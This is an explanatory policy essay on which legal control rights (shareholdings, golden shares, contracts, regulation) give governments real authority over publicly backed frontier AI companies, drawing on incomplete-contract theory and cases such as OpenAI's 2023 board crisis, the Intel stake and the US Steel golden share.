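# Government control rights in publicly backed frontier AI companies and infrastructure

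## What a control right is and when it gives real authority

Governments have long held legal powers over private companies that they partly finance, host on public land or allow to operate only with special permission. A state may own shares in a steelmaker, license a nuclear plant, or keep the right to run a railway if its operator fails. The same kinds of powers now come up in dealings with companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A *hybrid venture* is a privately run company or project that a government partly finances, hosts or specially permits. A *control right* is a legal entitlement to make, block or direct a decision in such a venture, or to get the information that the decision requires.

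Only some of the control rights that appear to let a government decide something actually do, and the reasons are much the same in a steel mill as in a data centre.

### Short of nationalization

In full nationalization, the state takes ownership of a company and runs it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for nationalizing AI companies because oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view. A separate R Street essay also objects to part-ownership, arguing that government stakes in transformative technology companies reliably lead to stagnation and cronyism.

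Some writers use the term "soft nationalization" for arrangements between these poles, in which the company stays private while the state collects particular powers over it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* outlines a likely American sequence. The government would first gain visibility through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. Some training runs and releases would then need permission, granted with conditions. The next stage would be operational integration, where the government directs part of a company's capacity and has priority access to hardware. An outright takeover would follow only if these measures fell short or a crisis hit, partly because it would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

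The essay argues that the fight has moved from ownership to authority over release. It cites two events from 2026. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disputed military uses of Anthropic's models, and the government directed a temporary restriction on Anthropic's model Fable 5, which left it unclear who had the power to decide.

Some popular proposals for public stakes in AI companies may not give governments any control. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had floated giving US sovereign funds 5% of the leading AI companies. Tech Policy Press suggests that companies might welcome this because a small state stake could work as political insurance. A 5% shareholder gets 5% of the dividends but does not necessarily get a say in the company's decisions.

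### A campus, a failed test and five decisions

In a hypothetical case, an AI company trains its models on a campus of data centres. The company leases the land from the US federal government, which also provided 20% of the money to build the campus. The company has just finished a new model and tested whether it would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The model failed the test by the company's own standard, but the company plans to release it anyway.

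The computing power and the *model weights* on the campus matter more than the land. The computing power is the chips that train and run models, along with the electricity they need. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A government that can close the campus may therefore be unable to stop the model, because the weights may already be on servers elsewhere.

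A right to block lets the government stop something a company wants to do, as the US government's veto rights in US Steel do. A right to command lets it make the company act. A right to know gives it only information. These rights are poor substitutes for each other, which is easy to miss because people tend to call them all "control". For example, the government can't use a veto over the release to obtain chips, or test reports to stop the release. Five decisions cover most of what a government might want in the campus case.

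| Decision | On the campus | Right it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | The model stays inside the company until someone understands the risk better | Block |
| Require or change safeguards | The company adds filters for dangerous biology questions, or limits who gets access | Command, or a block that the government lifts on conditions |
| Withdraw a deployed model | The company switches off a model that customers already use | Command |
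| Obtain test results and incident reports | The government reads the failed test and hears of later misuse | Know |
| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | Some of the chips, or the model itself, go to government work | Command |

### Who decides what the contract left out

A state can hold control rights as an owner, as a party to a contract or as a regulator. The standard account of why this matters comes from the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A contract assigns specific rights, and somebody has to decide the rest. Grossman and Hart call that power *residual control* and more or less define ownership as having it.

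In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a set number of copies of a book. It later becomes clear that another print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't cover further runs, so the owner of the press decides whether to print more.

On this account, an owner keeps every right over an asset except those it has given away by contract and those the government or someone else has taken. This gives the state three possible positions. As an owner, it decides whatever nobody else has a right to decide. As a contracting party, such as a landlord, lender or customer, it has only the rights it bargained for. As a regulator, it can impose whatever the law allows, including on companies it has never paid.

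Suppose a government owns the land under an AI company's campus, but not the chips or the model weights. The lease covers water, power and site security but not model releases. The company then decides whether to release a model, however alarming the test results are, because it owns the weights and the lease leaves that decision open. A 20% government contribution to the funding may or may not change this, because grants, loans and shares carry different rights, and even shareholders control a company only as a group, through a board. But if a statute lets an agency hold back dangerous models, the agency can do so whatever the lease covers.

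A government that could specify everything in advance in a lease or other contract would never need to own anything, as Hart (2003) argues in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*. But when a contract is incomplete, a contractor can comply with its terms and still do something the government did not intend. Hart gives the example of a prison builder who installs an electric fence so that the operator can hire fewer guards, which may not be what the government wanted. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) covers the general case. A private provider has a stronger incentive than a government employee both to improve quality and to cut costs, and it typically cuts costs too far because it ignores damage to any quality that the contract could not specify.

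A lease might require an AI company to run a biological-risk test before every release but not require the model to pass. The company could then release a model that failed the test without breaking the lease.

Venture capitalists have found a partial way around this. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes start-up contracts that shift control when something measurable happens. For instance, the investor may get control of the board if earnings fall below a set level. A government could ask for a similar contract in which a failed safety test shifts control. It would probably want an outsider to run the test, since a company that designs and grades its own test has some influence over whether control shifts.

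Buying the whole company would give the government residual control, but that control may be less valuable than it seems. In Hart's example, the owner of a power plant buys the coal mine next door to be able to order cleaner coal. The purchase helps because the owner can replace a mine manager who refuses. If the manager is indispensable, the manager can still refuse without a huge raise, and the owner has gained very little.

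### The right to decide and the power to decide

Even if the government gets a right that covers the release, it may not control the decision in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Their model shows how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, even when everyone obeys the rules.

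A principal (here, the government) has the right to choose among several projects, or to choose none. An agent (the company) makes proposals. At first neither can tell the good projects from the bad ones, and each spends effort on finding out. The principal learns the answer with probability E, the agent with probability e. A principal that knows the answer picks its own favourite. If only the agent knows, the principal approves the agent's proposal, because a blind choice of its own could turn out much worse. If neither knows, nothing happens. The agent's informed proposal therefore prevails with probability

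(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the government has the right to decide in every case, but understands the choice 20% of the time, while the company understands it 90% of the time. The government then relies on its own judgement in 20% of cases, and the company's proposal prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to act.

How much the government loses depends on how closely its aims match the company's. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the principal can expect E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B, where B is the value to the principal of its favourite project and α is the average fraction of that value it gets from the agent's favourite. If α is 0.9, the government gets about 85% of B, so mostly rubber-stamping the company's choices does little harm, but if α is 0.5 it gets only 56%. When a company wants to release a model that failed a biological-risk test, α is presumably nearer the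 lower figure, at least for that decision.

Closer supervision helps, but an agent that expects the principal to overrule it puts less effort into finding good projects. Dividing the right among several agencies can strengthen or weaken government control, because more officials can object but the company can also play them against each other.

In the model, the agent benefits from helping the principal learn more only if the principal's preferred project would give the agent, on average, a share of its own best outcome larger than e. If e is 0.9, a company that expects to get less than 90% of what it wants from a well-informed government does better by keeping the government uninformed. This is a good argument for giving the government rights to information that don't depend on the company's goodwill.

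Aghion and Tirole note one large exception in a footnote. An uninformed principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposal only if it prefers even a mediocre project to no project. If one of the options would instead do the principal serious harm, and the principal can verify whatever evidence the agent shows it, then it can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful option. The principal then needs only to check an answer, which is easier than finding one.

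This version seems more relevant to dangerous AI models, but it applies only if the company must get the government's approval before releasing a model. If the company may release unless the government objects, a government that doesn't understand the model has no grounds to object, and the release goes ahead.

A right to reverse a decision after it has been made is weaker still. When reversing a project is costly, the principal does so only if the damage exceeds the cost, so many bad decisions stand. The cost is higher when customers have built their business on a deployed model. If the company has published the weights, ordering it to withdraw the model will not recover the copies.

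### Four conditions

Residual control and the authority model together suggest what has to be true before a right gives real authority.

1. The right covers the decision. Otherwise the decision falls to whoever has residual control, as with the lease that has no clause on releases.
2. The holder learns of the decision in time. Aghion and Tirole find that the shorter a product's useful life, the more cursory the principal's check. They note that directors who wait for the annual report to arrive before getting involved usually have to approve it.
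3. The holder can judge the decision, or can at least check evidence and insist on seeing it. An agency with too many companies to watch will do this badly even with good staff.
4. The holder has a sanction that it is willing to use. The authority model takes this for granted, since its agent always obeys. Hart's mine manager is a reminder that real ones may not.

If any one of these is missing, the right exists only on paper. American policy in late 2026 looks weakest on judgement. *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (IANS, 2026) relays a report that Washington increasingly depends on private firms to assess powerful AI systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms that technology leaders took away from the White House that September as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

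### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-known case of formal authority failing in an AI company did not involve a government. OpenAI was a nonprofit with a commercial arm, and the nonprofit's board governed both. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said it did so because he was "not consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work. The board plainly had the right to make this decision. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded, according to a summary OpenAI published, that the board had acted within its broad discretion.

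By their own account, OpenAI's directors had struggled for some time to get information promptly and to judge whether it was reliable. Helen Toner, one of them, said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Fortune (2024) reported. Toner also alleged that chief executive Sam Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, according to a second Fortune (2024) article. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board's oversight depended on management keeping the directors informed, and that they had come to doubt what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

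These accounts come from people who fired him. Altman told the same court he was honest and trustworthy, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). The jury sided with him over Musk (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). But Musk's claim was that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what the directors knew.

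OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman and used it, but the dismissal lasted only four days. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and some considered writing their holdings down to zero. His dismissal also put in doubt a planned purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. OpenAI decided to rehire him on 21 November. WilmerHale found that the board had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company.

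OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 is a large-scale example of Hart's indispensable manager. The board could remove him, but about 90% of the staff were ready to leave with him, and a frontier AI company without its researchers has little left except computing costs.

WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode is not an example of a failed safety veto. A government is also in a different position from the board, because its statutes and fines still apply if employees quit. A government with its own money in the venture is more exposed to staff leaving. If it blocks the release on the campus and the researchers leave for a competitor, the government has funded a fifth of a data centre that sits idle, and any agency that relied on the company's models has to find another supplier.

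## Government shareholdings without governance rights

The US government now holds or has agreed to take stakes in about 40 companies, mostly on terms that give it little say in them. From the 1950s until 2025, its shareholdings in private companies were mostly part of temporary rescues, according to *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025).

### What a shareholder can do

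In a typical American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, vote on mergers and a few other big changes, and can sue directors who breach their duties. They can also propose resolutions, though most are nonbinding. The board oversees the business and appoints the executives who run it day to day. Even a shareholder with 60% of the votes, roughly what the government held in General Motors after the 2009 rescue, can't order a factory to open, although a majority holder can replace the directors with people who will give the order.

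Suppose the government's 20% contribution to the AI campus had bought a fifth of the company's shares. The government would have a fifth of the votes for directors, but shareholders would not vote on whether to release the model that failed its biological-risk test.

### The Intel deal

The government's largest holding is in the chipmaker Intel, which agreed in August 2025 to issue up to 433.3 million shares to the Department of Commerce. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file after major events, the government would pay $8.87 billion, or about $20.47 a share, for what was then a 9.9% stake. Intel was already due to receive this money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, including $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chip programme.

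Commerce received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some payments never arrive, for any reason, Commerce gets half of the remaining shares without paying for them and Intel cancels the rest. Intel (2026) reported 5.02 billion shares outstanding in March 2026, so the combined 433.3 million shares had fallen to about 8.6% of the total.

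*Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (Price, Liedtke and Buckley, 2025) reported that Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that week that the government would hold non-voting shares. The shares do carry votes, but Commerce has agreed to cast them for the Intel board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board has not recommended, which would normally include any resolution from Commerce itself that the board opposed.

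The promise therefore strengthens the directors, whom shareholders are supposed to hold to account. Holders of about 79% of Intel's shares took part in its May 2026 annual meeting, and a block of 433.3 million shares would be nearly 11% of those represented. Intel warned its other investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence over the choice of directors.

Commerce can vote freely in three situations: when a vote concerns a breach of the deal, would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government, or would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal. It also never has to vote in a way that breaks the law. The exception for the government relationship is broad enough that its scope could be disputed, but it applies only to matters put to a shareholder vote.

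The deal also includes a five-year warrant, which is a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. Commerce can buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its chipmaking foundry business falls below 51%. Intel's shares closed at $93.74 on 27 October 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). At that price, if Intel sold control of the foundry, Commerce could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $22.5 billion, largely at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant is a strong deterrent and the only term of the share deal aimed at a particular business decision. But it doesn't give Commerce the power to block a sale, so Intel could still sell if a buyer offered enough.

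An unhappy shareholder can usually threaten to sell. Commerce could not sell at all for the first year. Since August 2026 it has been able to sell only through offerings spread across many investors, so it cannot sell the whole block to a rival that wants to replace Intel's management.

### What the government gave up

Before the deal, Commerce had a grant agreement with Intel that came with conditions. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, lists the ones that Commerce dropped:

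- project milestones that Intel had to reach before it was paid
- a share of the cash from each project above set thresholds
- workforce policies beyond what the law requires.

Intel still cannot spend the grant money on dividends or share buybacks. It also still faces limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries, on joint research with certain foreign entities and on selling control to prohibited buyers. If it breaks these rules, Commerce may be able to demand repayment.

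The milestones were the closest thing the government had to a right to direct Intel, because the Commerce Department could withhold money until Intel built what it had promised. Harrell argues that giving them up went against the spirit of the CHIPS Act, since the government got shares instead of a guarantee of new factories.

The best defence of the trade is that the milestones may have had little value. Intel lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and had repeatedly delayed its Ohio plant, and Harrell thinks it plausible that the company could not have met its commitments. Cutting off its money might have led to fewer factories, in which case the government was unlikely to do it.

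Still, the government could have used these conditions in a later negotiation, even if it doesn't want to enforce them today. Giving them up left it with less say over what Intel builds. In return, it got an investment that, by Ehsan's calculation, had grown from $8.9 billion to about $40.6 billion by late October 2026.

### How many stakes, and under what law

The Trump administration held stakes in 41 private businesses as of 1 December 2026 (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, Hillman's tracker at the Council on Foreign Relations, counts deals instead of companies and lists 48, worth $30.3 billion. The Department of Commerce accounts for 29, the Department of Defense for 13, the Development Finance Corporation (the government's development bank) for six and the Department of Energy for two. The agency figures total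 50, presumably because some deals involve two agencies.

Tallies differ partly because they use different definitions. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts each company once, includes pending deals and unexercised warrants, and excludes the development bank's investments because Congress expressly authorised them. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) found that the government has no consolidated list of its own. A special inspector general reported to Congress every quarter on the 2008 bank rescue, but the present portfolio has no similar oversight. No single office tracks the government's shares, which would probably make it hard to use them to steer companies.

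Newer deals give the government, if anything, weaker control rights than the Intel deal. In October 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent for $389 million in research awards to four companies, including the fusion developers Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Ehsan quotes the condition attached to each award: "a minority, non-controlling, non-voting equity stake".

Almost no statute expressly allows these purchases. Harrell sets out the laws that the government is probably relying on:

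| Law | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act | Financial assistance to chipmakers, through flexible contracts | Intel |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Purchases and other support to expand production of critical goods | MP Materials, a rare-earths miner |
| Foreign-investment review | Conditions on foreign takeovers that raise security risks | The special share in US Steel |
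| BUILD Act of 2018 | Minority equity investments, expressly | Development Finance Corporation deals |

The main obstacle is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which requires an agency to have specific authority from Congress to set up or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency". Harrell expects the government to argue that Intel is not acting as an agency and that a minority shareholder does not control the company. This argument gets weaker as a stake carries more votes and board seats, so the law gives agencies a reason to prefer passive holdings.

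A company that agreed to a deal is unlikely to challenge it in court, but others might. According to the investment bank Jefferies, an Intel shareholder has sued in Delaware, accusing the board of giving the government about $11 billion in stock for nothing meaningful in return and asking the court to void the deal.

Congress could also change the terms. Intel warns in its filing that Commerce may unilaterally amend the agreement to comply with future federal law, so a new statute could conceivably turn a passive stake into an active one. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and plan to scrutinise companies that sought President Trump's favour, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Political Wire's *Democrats Eye Trump’s Stakes in Companies* (2026). Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that some progressives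 would rather use the stakes than sell them and, looking ahead to 2028, are already considering how the holdings could serve their own goals.

### Proposals for AI companies

The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered in July 2026 would be smaller than the Intel holding. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI presented the idea as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. The plan also covered shares in Google, Meta and Anthropic, but Tom's Hardware noted that these companies had not indicated that they would take part.

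The talks that June were about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, not the government buying them, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, which cites the news site NOTUS. A company that donates its shares is well placed to choose what rights come with them. Other ideas in circulation went further, including government representatives on company boards, according to The Financial Express.

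Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, filed in June 2026, would take 50% of the voting shares of US AI companies. His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. Unlike the OpenAI offer, this stake would give the government real power over the companies. Many small shareholders don't vote, so a holder with half the votes would usually decide who sits on the board. The result could differ at a company such as Meta, where half the shares may not carry half the votes because the founder's shares carry ten votes each.

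Neither proposal appears to have produced a stake by early December 2026. CBS News named the chipmaker Nvidia as the possible next holding, after a report that Trump had raised investing in it. Jefferies considered the broader proposals unlikely to become law soon. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. He could reintroduce it in the new Congress, but Trump could veto it.

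### Does owning part of a company give influence over safety?

Owning part of an AI company lets a government influence how safely the company behaves only if the shares carry votes that the government is free to cast, those votes affect safety decisions, and the government knows when to act and wants to.

Voting rights are the easiest governance rights to check because the contract specifies them. The research awards of October 2026 give the government no votes, and Commerce must generally vote its Intel shares as Intel's board recommends. A 5% stake in OpenAI might come with votes, but other shareholders would still hold 95% of the shares.

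Even if a government could vote its shares without restriction, it could influence the five decisions only through the choice of directors. A large shareholder can threaten to replace the board, but this works slowly, and a company can release a model long before the next annual meeting.

The government would also struggle to know when to act, because a shareholder without information rights learns roughly what the public learns. It would learn of the failed biological-risk test on the campus only if the company published the result or someone leaked it. Shares on Intel's terms would therefore secure none of the five decisions, not even the one that requires only information.

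A chief executive will take a call from the president whatever the contract says, but the Intel case suggests that this influence has little to do with owning shares. The government had it before it owned any of Intel's shares, and used it to get them. On 7 August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in Chinese technology companies. Tan went to the White House, Trump dropped the demand, and Intel agreed to the stake about two weeks after Trump's original post.

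Trump also pushed for Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, when the government held no stake in the company. Tom's Hardware reported that the government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only days before the 5% offer became public. The government can put pressure on companies because it controls export licences, contracts and subsidies, and because a president can move a share price with a post. Owning shares may make the contact more regular. But informal pressure depends on what a president happens to care about, and the complaint about Tan had nothing to do with product safety.

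The last condition, that the government must want to act, may be the hardest to meet. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit a release. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* raises the same conflict between the government's roles as investor and regulator over export controls. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1 trillion in its planned stock-market listing. At $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, and the government would lose $5 billion on paper if delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by a tenth.

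This objection is somewhat weaker because the federal government already has a financial interest in AI companies. Its 21% tax on corporate profits gives it a bigger claim on a company's success than a 5% stake would, and it would also bear much of the cost of a disaster. However, people would follow the value of a public stake day to day, which they don't do with the expected tax receipts from one company. If the fund paid every household a dividend, voters would also have a reason to oppose a delay. A ring-fenced fund run separately from the regulator would reduce the conflict, but the regulator could no longer use the fund's votes.

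### South Korea's 51% stake

A majority stake would give a government enough votes, but it may be hard to get. In 2025, South Korea invited companies to build and run a National AI Computing Center through a joint venture that would be 51% publicly owned. No company bid, either then or when the government repeated the tender on the same basic terms.

Companies reportedly disliked the public majority, which would have left them running a business they did not control. They also objected to a provision that could have required them to buy out the public investors, and to a target for using Korean-made AI chips. The government then cut the public share to below 30% and dropped the buy-out provision and the chip target. In October 2025, a consortium led by Samsung SDS, an IT services company, submitted the only bid.

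Because the government changed all these terms at once, the tender can't show how much the 51% mattered by itself. Its outcome is consistent with the American experience with chips. Harrell writes that when Commerce designed its grants under President Biden, most chipmakers would have refused money that came with government shareholdings and kept building in Asia. Intel accepted a government shareholding in 2025 because it was in trouble. A frontier AI company with plenty of private investors can refuse public money that comes with government control, unless the government also controls something the company can't get elsewhere.

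## Golden shares and veto rights

In June 2025 the US government gave Nippon Steel the permission it needed to buy US Steel, and received a single share in US Steel. The government paid nothing for the share and earns nothing from it, but can use it to veto ten kinds of company decision. On paper, that is far more control than the Commerce Department got over Intel for $8.9 billion.

A *golden share* is a special share that carries vetoes over specified company decisions, usually with little or no economic value. Britain used them widely when it privatized companies such as the defence contractor BAE and the air traffic controller NATS (Bauerle Danzman, 2025, *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his ‘golden share’?*). Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer comes with about 5% of the equity and lets the government block a takeover.

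Some writers call almost any government stake a golden share. R Street applies the term to OpenAI's 5% proposal and to the French government's 2015 fight with the carmaker Renault. But France held ordinary shares in Renault, so it had to win a vote. It spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake from 15% to almost 20%, and a law that doubles the votes of long-term shareholders gave it more voting power. A golden share covering the same subject would have let France veto the decision without buying more shares.

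A board seat lets the government vote on company decisions, but the other directors can outvote it. A covenant is a promise in a contract. If a borrower breaks a covenant not to sell a factory, its bank can call in the loan or sue, but the buyer usually keeps the factory. A veto in the company's charter can invalidate the act itself, because the charter limits what the company has power to do. US Steel's charter makes any listed act "null and void" if the company does it without consent.

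### US Steel's Class G share

The government's leverage came from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. President Biden had blocked the purchase in January 2025. Trump's order of that June, White House's *REGARDING THE PROPOSED ACQUISITION OF UNITED STATES STEEL CORPORATION BY NIPPON STEEL*, kept the prohibition unless the companies signed a national security agreement and continued to comply with it. That agreement is unpublished, but the vetoes are in US Steel's charter, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the clause. Without the government's written consent, US Steel may not:

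- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except for temporary idling or events beyond its control
- reduce, waive or delay its promised capital investment
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad
- make a material acquisition of a US business that competes with it or its suppliers
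- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a published index
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030
- make material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, unless it intends them to benefit the company, its operations or its customers
- accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from research aid and loans on commercial terms
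- depart from the government's recommendations on trade cases
- amend the charter, except as the security agreement provides.

Some of these vetoes are weaker than they appear. US Steel could presumably describe almost any change of supplier as good for the company. The price floor applies only to spot sales, which made up 24% of sales in the company's flat-rolled business in 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). An S&P Global analyst thought existing contracts already limited deep discounts. The vetoes over plant closures and investment matter more, and the veto over charter amendments stops the company from removing the other vetoes without the government's consent.

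The holder of the share can also appoint one director. While Donald Trump is president, the charter requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, it requires consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. When the Associated Press asked why for its article *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*, the White House replied that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", which contradicts the charter.

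In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) stated on 20 November that he held the share himself. He named William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, as his designee, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board. Each man serves for as long as he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The letter cites a sixth version of the charter, but the vetoes above come from the fifth, which The Deep Dive describes in *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*.

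### Granite City

The first dispute came within three months. The Granite City plant had not made its own steel since 2023, when US Steel idled its last working blast furnace, but it still processed steel slabs from elsewhere. In early September 2025, US Steel announced that it would end this work too and concentrate processing at plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. The company said it would not lay off any of the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay.

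Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told US Steel that Trump would use the golden share, according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). On Friday 19 September, US Steel dropped its plan to stop supplying slabs to Granite City and said it would continue "indefinitely". The White House announced the following Monday that it had used "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" to block the plan. US Steel would not discuss that account.

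The government threatened a veto but never had to issue one, even though US Steel had an arguable case. The charter forbids idling the plant but allows temporary idling, and a plant with 800 paid workers and no slabs could plausibly fall under either the ban or the exception. The United Steelworkers union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while US Steel insisted that it was in full compliance, and no court had to decide who was right.

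The threat wasn't the only pressure on the company. In a post that Transport Topics (2025) reproduced, the local congresswoman, Nikki Budzinski, credited the reversal to pressure that "we" had applied. Still, the timing fits the White House's account, and US Steel's only explanation was that it had "found a solution".

In December 2025 US Steel began to restart one of Granite City's two blast furnaces, and by 30 March 2026 the plant was making steel again, with about 400 new employees. U.S. Steel (2026) attributed the restart to customer demand and ordinary business planning. The golden share could not have required it, because the furnace was already idle when the share was created and a veto over idling cannot force a restart. The veto over closing the plant expires in June 2027.

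The Granite City plan was also easy for the government to monitor. US Steel announced it in advance, anyone could understand it, and the company could reverse it by sending more slabs. But an AI company can release a model in an afternoon, and officials may not know what the model can do.

### How strong is the veto?

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the share is lawful and useful. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security. They can review the terms of the resulting agreement, but they would judge those terms against a security concern that the executive branch defined. Constitutional challenges, including due process claims, remain possible, but the comment finds no obvious violation and notes that the companies agreed to the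 terms.

The comment argues that a golden share is more flexible than an ordinary CFIUS agreement, which tends to set fixed terms. With a golden share, the company can explain to the government that conditions have changed and ask it not to use the veto. Former officials told S&P Global that much of the substance was familiar, since CFIUS often requires a government-approved director or continued operations in the United States. They found the share itself, the president's personal role and the investment commitment more unusual.

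The Harvard comment goes further and suggests that the share obliges US Steel to act loyally towards the government as a stockholder. That seems overstated, because the charter stops the company from doing ten things and otherwise leaves it free to pursue its own interests.

Bauerle Danzman thinks the government has extraordinary control but weak means of enforcing it. If steel prices collapsed and Nippon stopped spending the roughly $11 billion it has promised, the government could refuse its consent, but that wouldn't get the money invested. She expects the problem to be worst in a weak economy, when the company can least afford to comply.

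Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of decision. Declaring an act void works well when the act exists only in law. If US Steel signs a merger without consent, a court can treat the merger as if it never happened. It can't do the same for a furnace that has already been shut down or an investment that was never made. For those, the government would need a court order, a penalty or the threat in Trump's June order, which makes the whole purchase depend on continued compliance. Nippon might doubt that a president would unwind a takeover worth more than $14 billion over one plant.

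The share may also give the government influence over decisions not on the list. In The Dispatch's example, Nippon plans a partnership with a Chinese steelmaker in Asia. The charter doesn't cover that, but Washington could threaten to veto an unrelated decision in the United States until Nippon dropped the plan. A company facing that risk has to guess what each new administration will want. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*, one observer warned that US Steel's strategy could change with elections, as regulation already does.

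Bauerle Danzman argues that all this should make a company worth less to its other investors, but the evidence from privatized companies is more reassuring. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2009), by Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio, examined companies that governments in developed countries had sold. At the end of 2000, those governments were still the largest shareholder or held special powers in nearly two-thirds of them. Common-law countries, such as Britain, tended to use golden shares, while civil-law countries more often kept large shareholdings. The study found no clear sign that keeping control lowered the companies' market value. But a veto that a government rarely uses may cost investors little, and share prices don't show whether the governments got the decisions they wanted.

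The legal basis for the US Steel golden share applies only to some AI companies. CFIUS can demand a golden share because a foreign buyer needs its approval. An American AI company without a relevant foreign investor doesn't need that approval, so the government would have to bargain for the share with something else, such as the land and money for the campus.

### Criteria, deadlines and courts in Europe

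European Union law requires governments to justify golden shares. A veto can deter investors from other member states, so it restricts the free movement of capital. On 4 June 2002, the EU Court of Justice issued a group of judgments setting out what a government must show.

*Commission v Belgium* (C-503/99) concerned golden shares in two energy companies, which owned pipelines and other gas infrastructure. The energy minister could oppose the sale of strategic assets, or a change in their use, if it threatened national energy policy. The court upheld the arrangement because the companies did not need advance approval and the minister's power to object was limited. The minister had to object within strict time limits, could do so only over certain decisions about strategic assets, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

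The court ruled against Portugal in *Commission v Portugal* (C-367/98). Portugal had capped foreign holdings in some privatized companies and required its finance minister's approval for anyone to buy more than 10% of the votes. The caps discriminated against foreigners. Portugal defended the approval requirement on economic grounds, such as choosing strong partners for the companies, but the court held that general economic aims cannot justify such a restriction. It added that an approval scheme needs objective criteria that investors know in advance and a legal remedy for those it affects.

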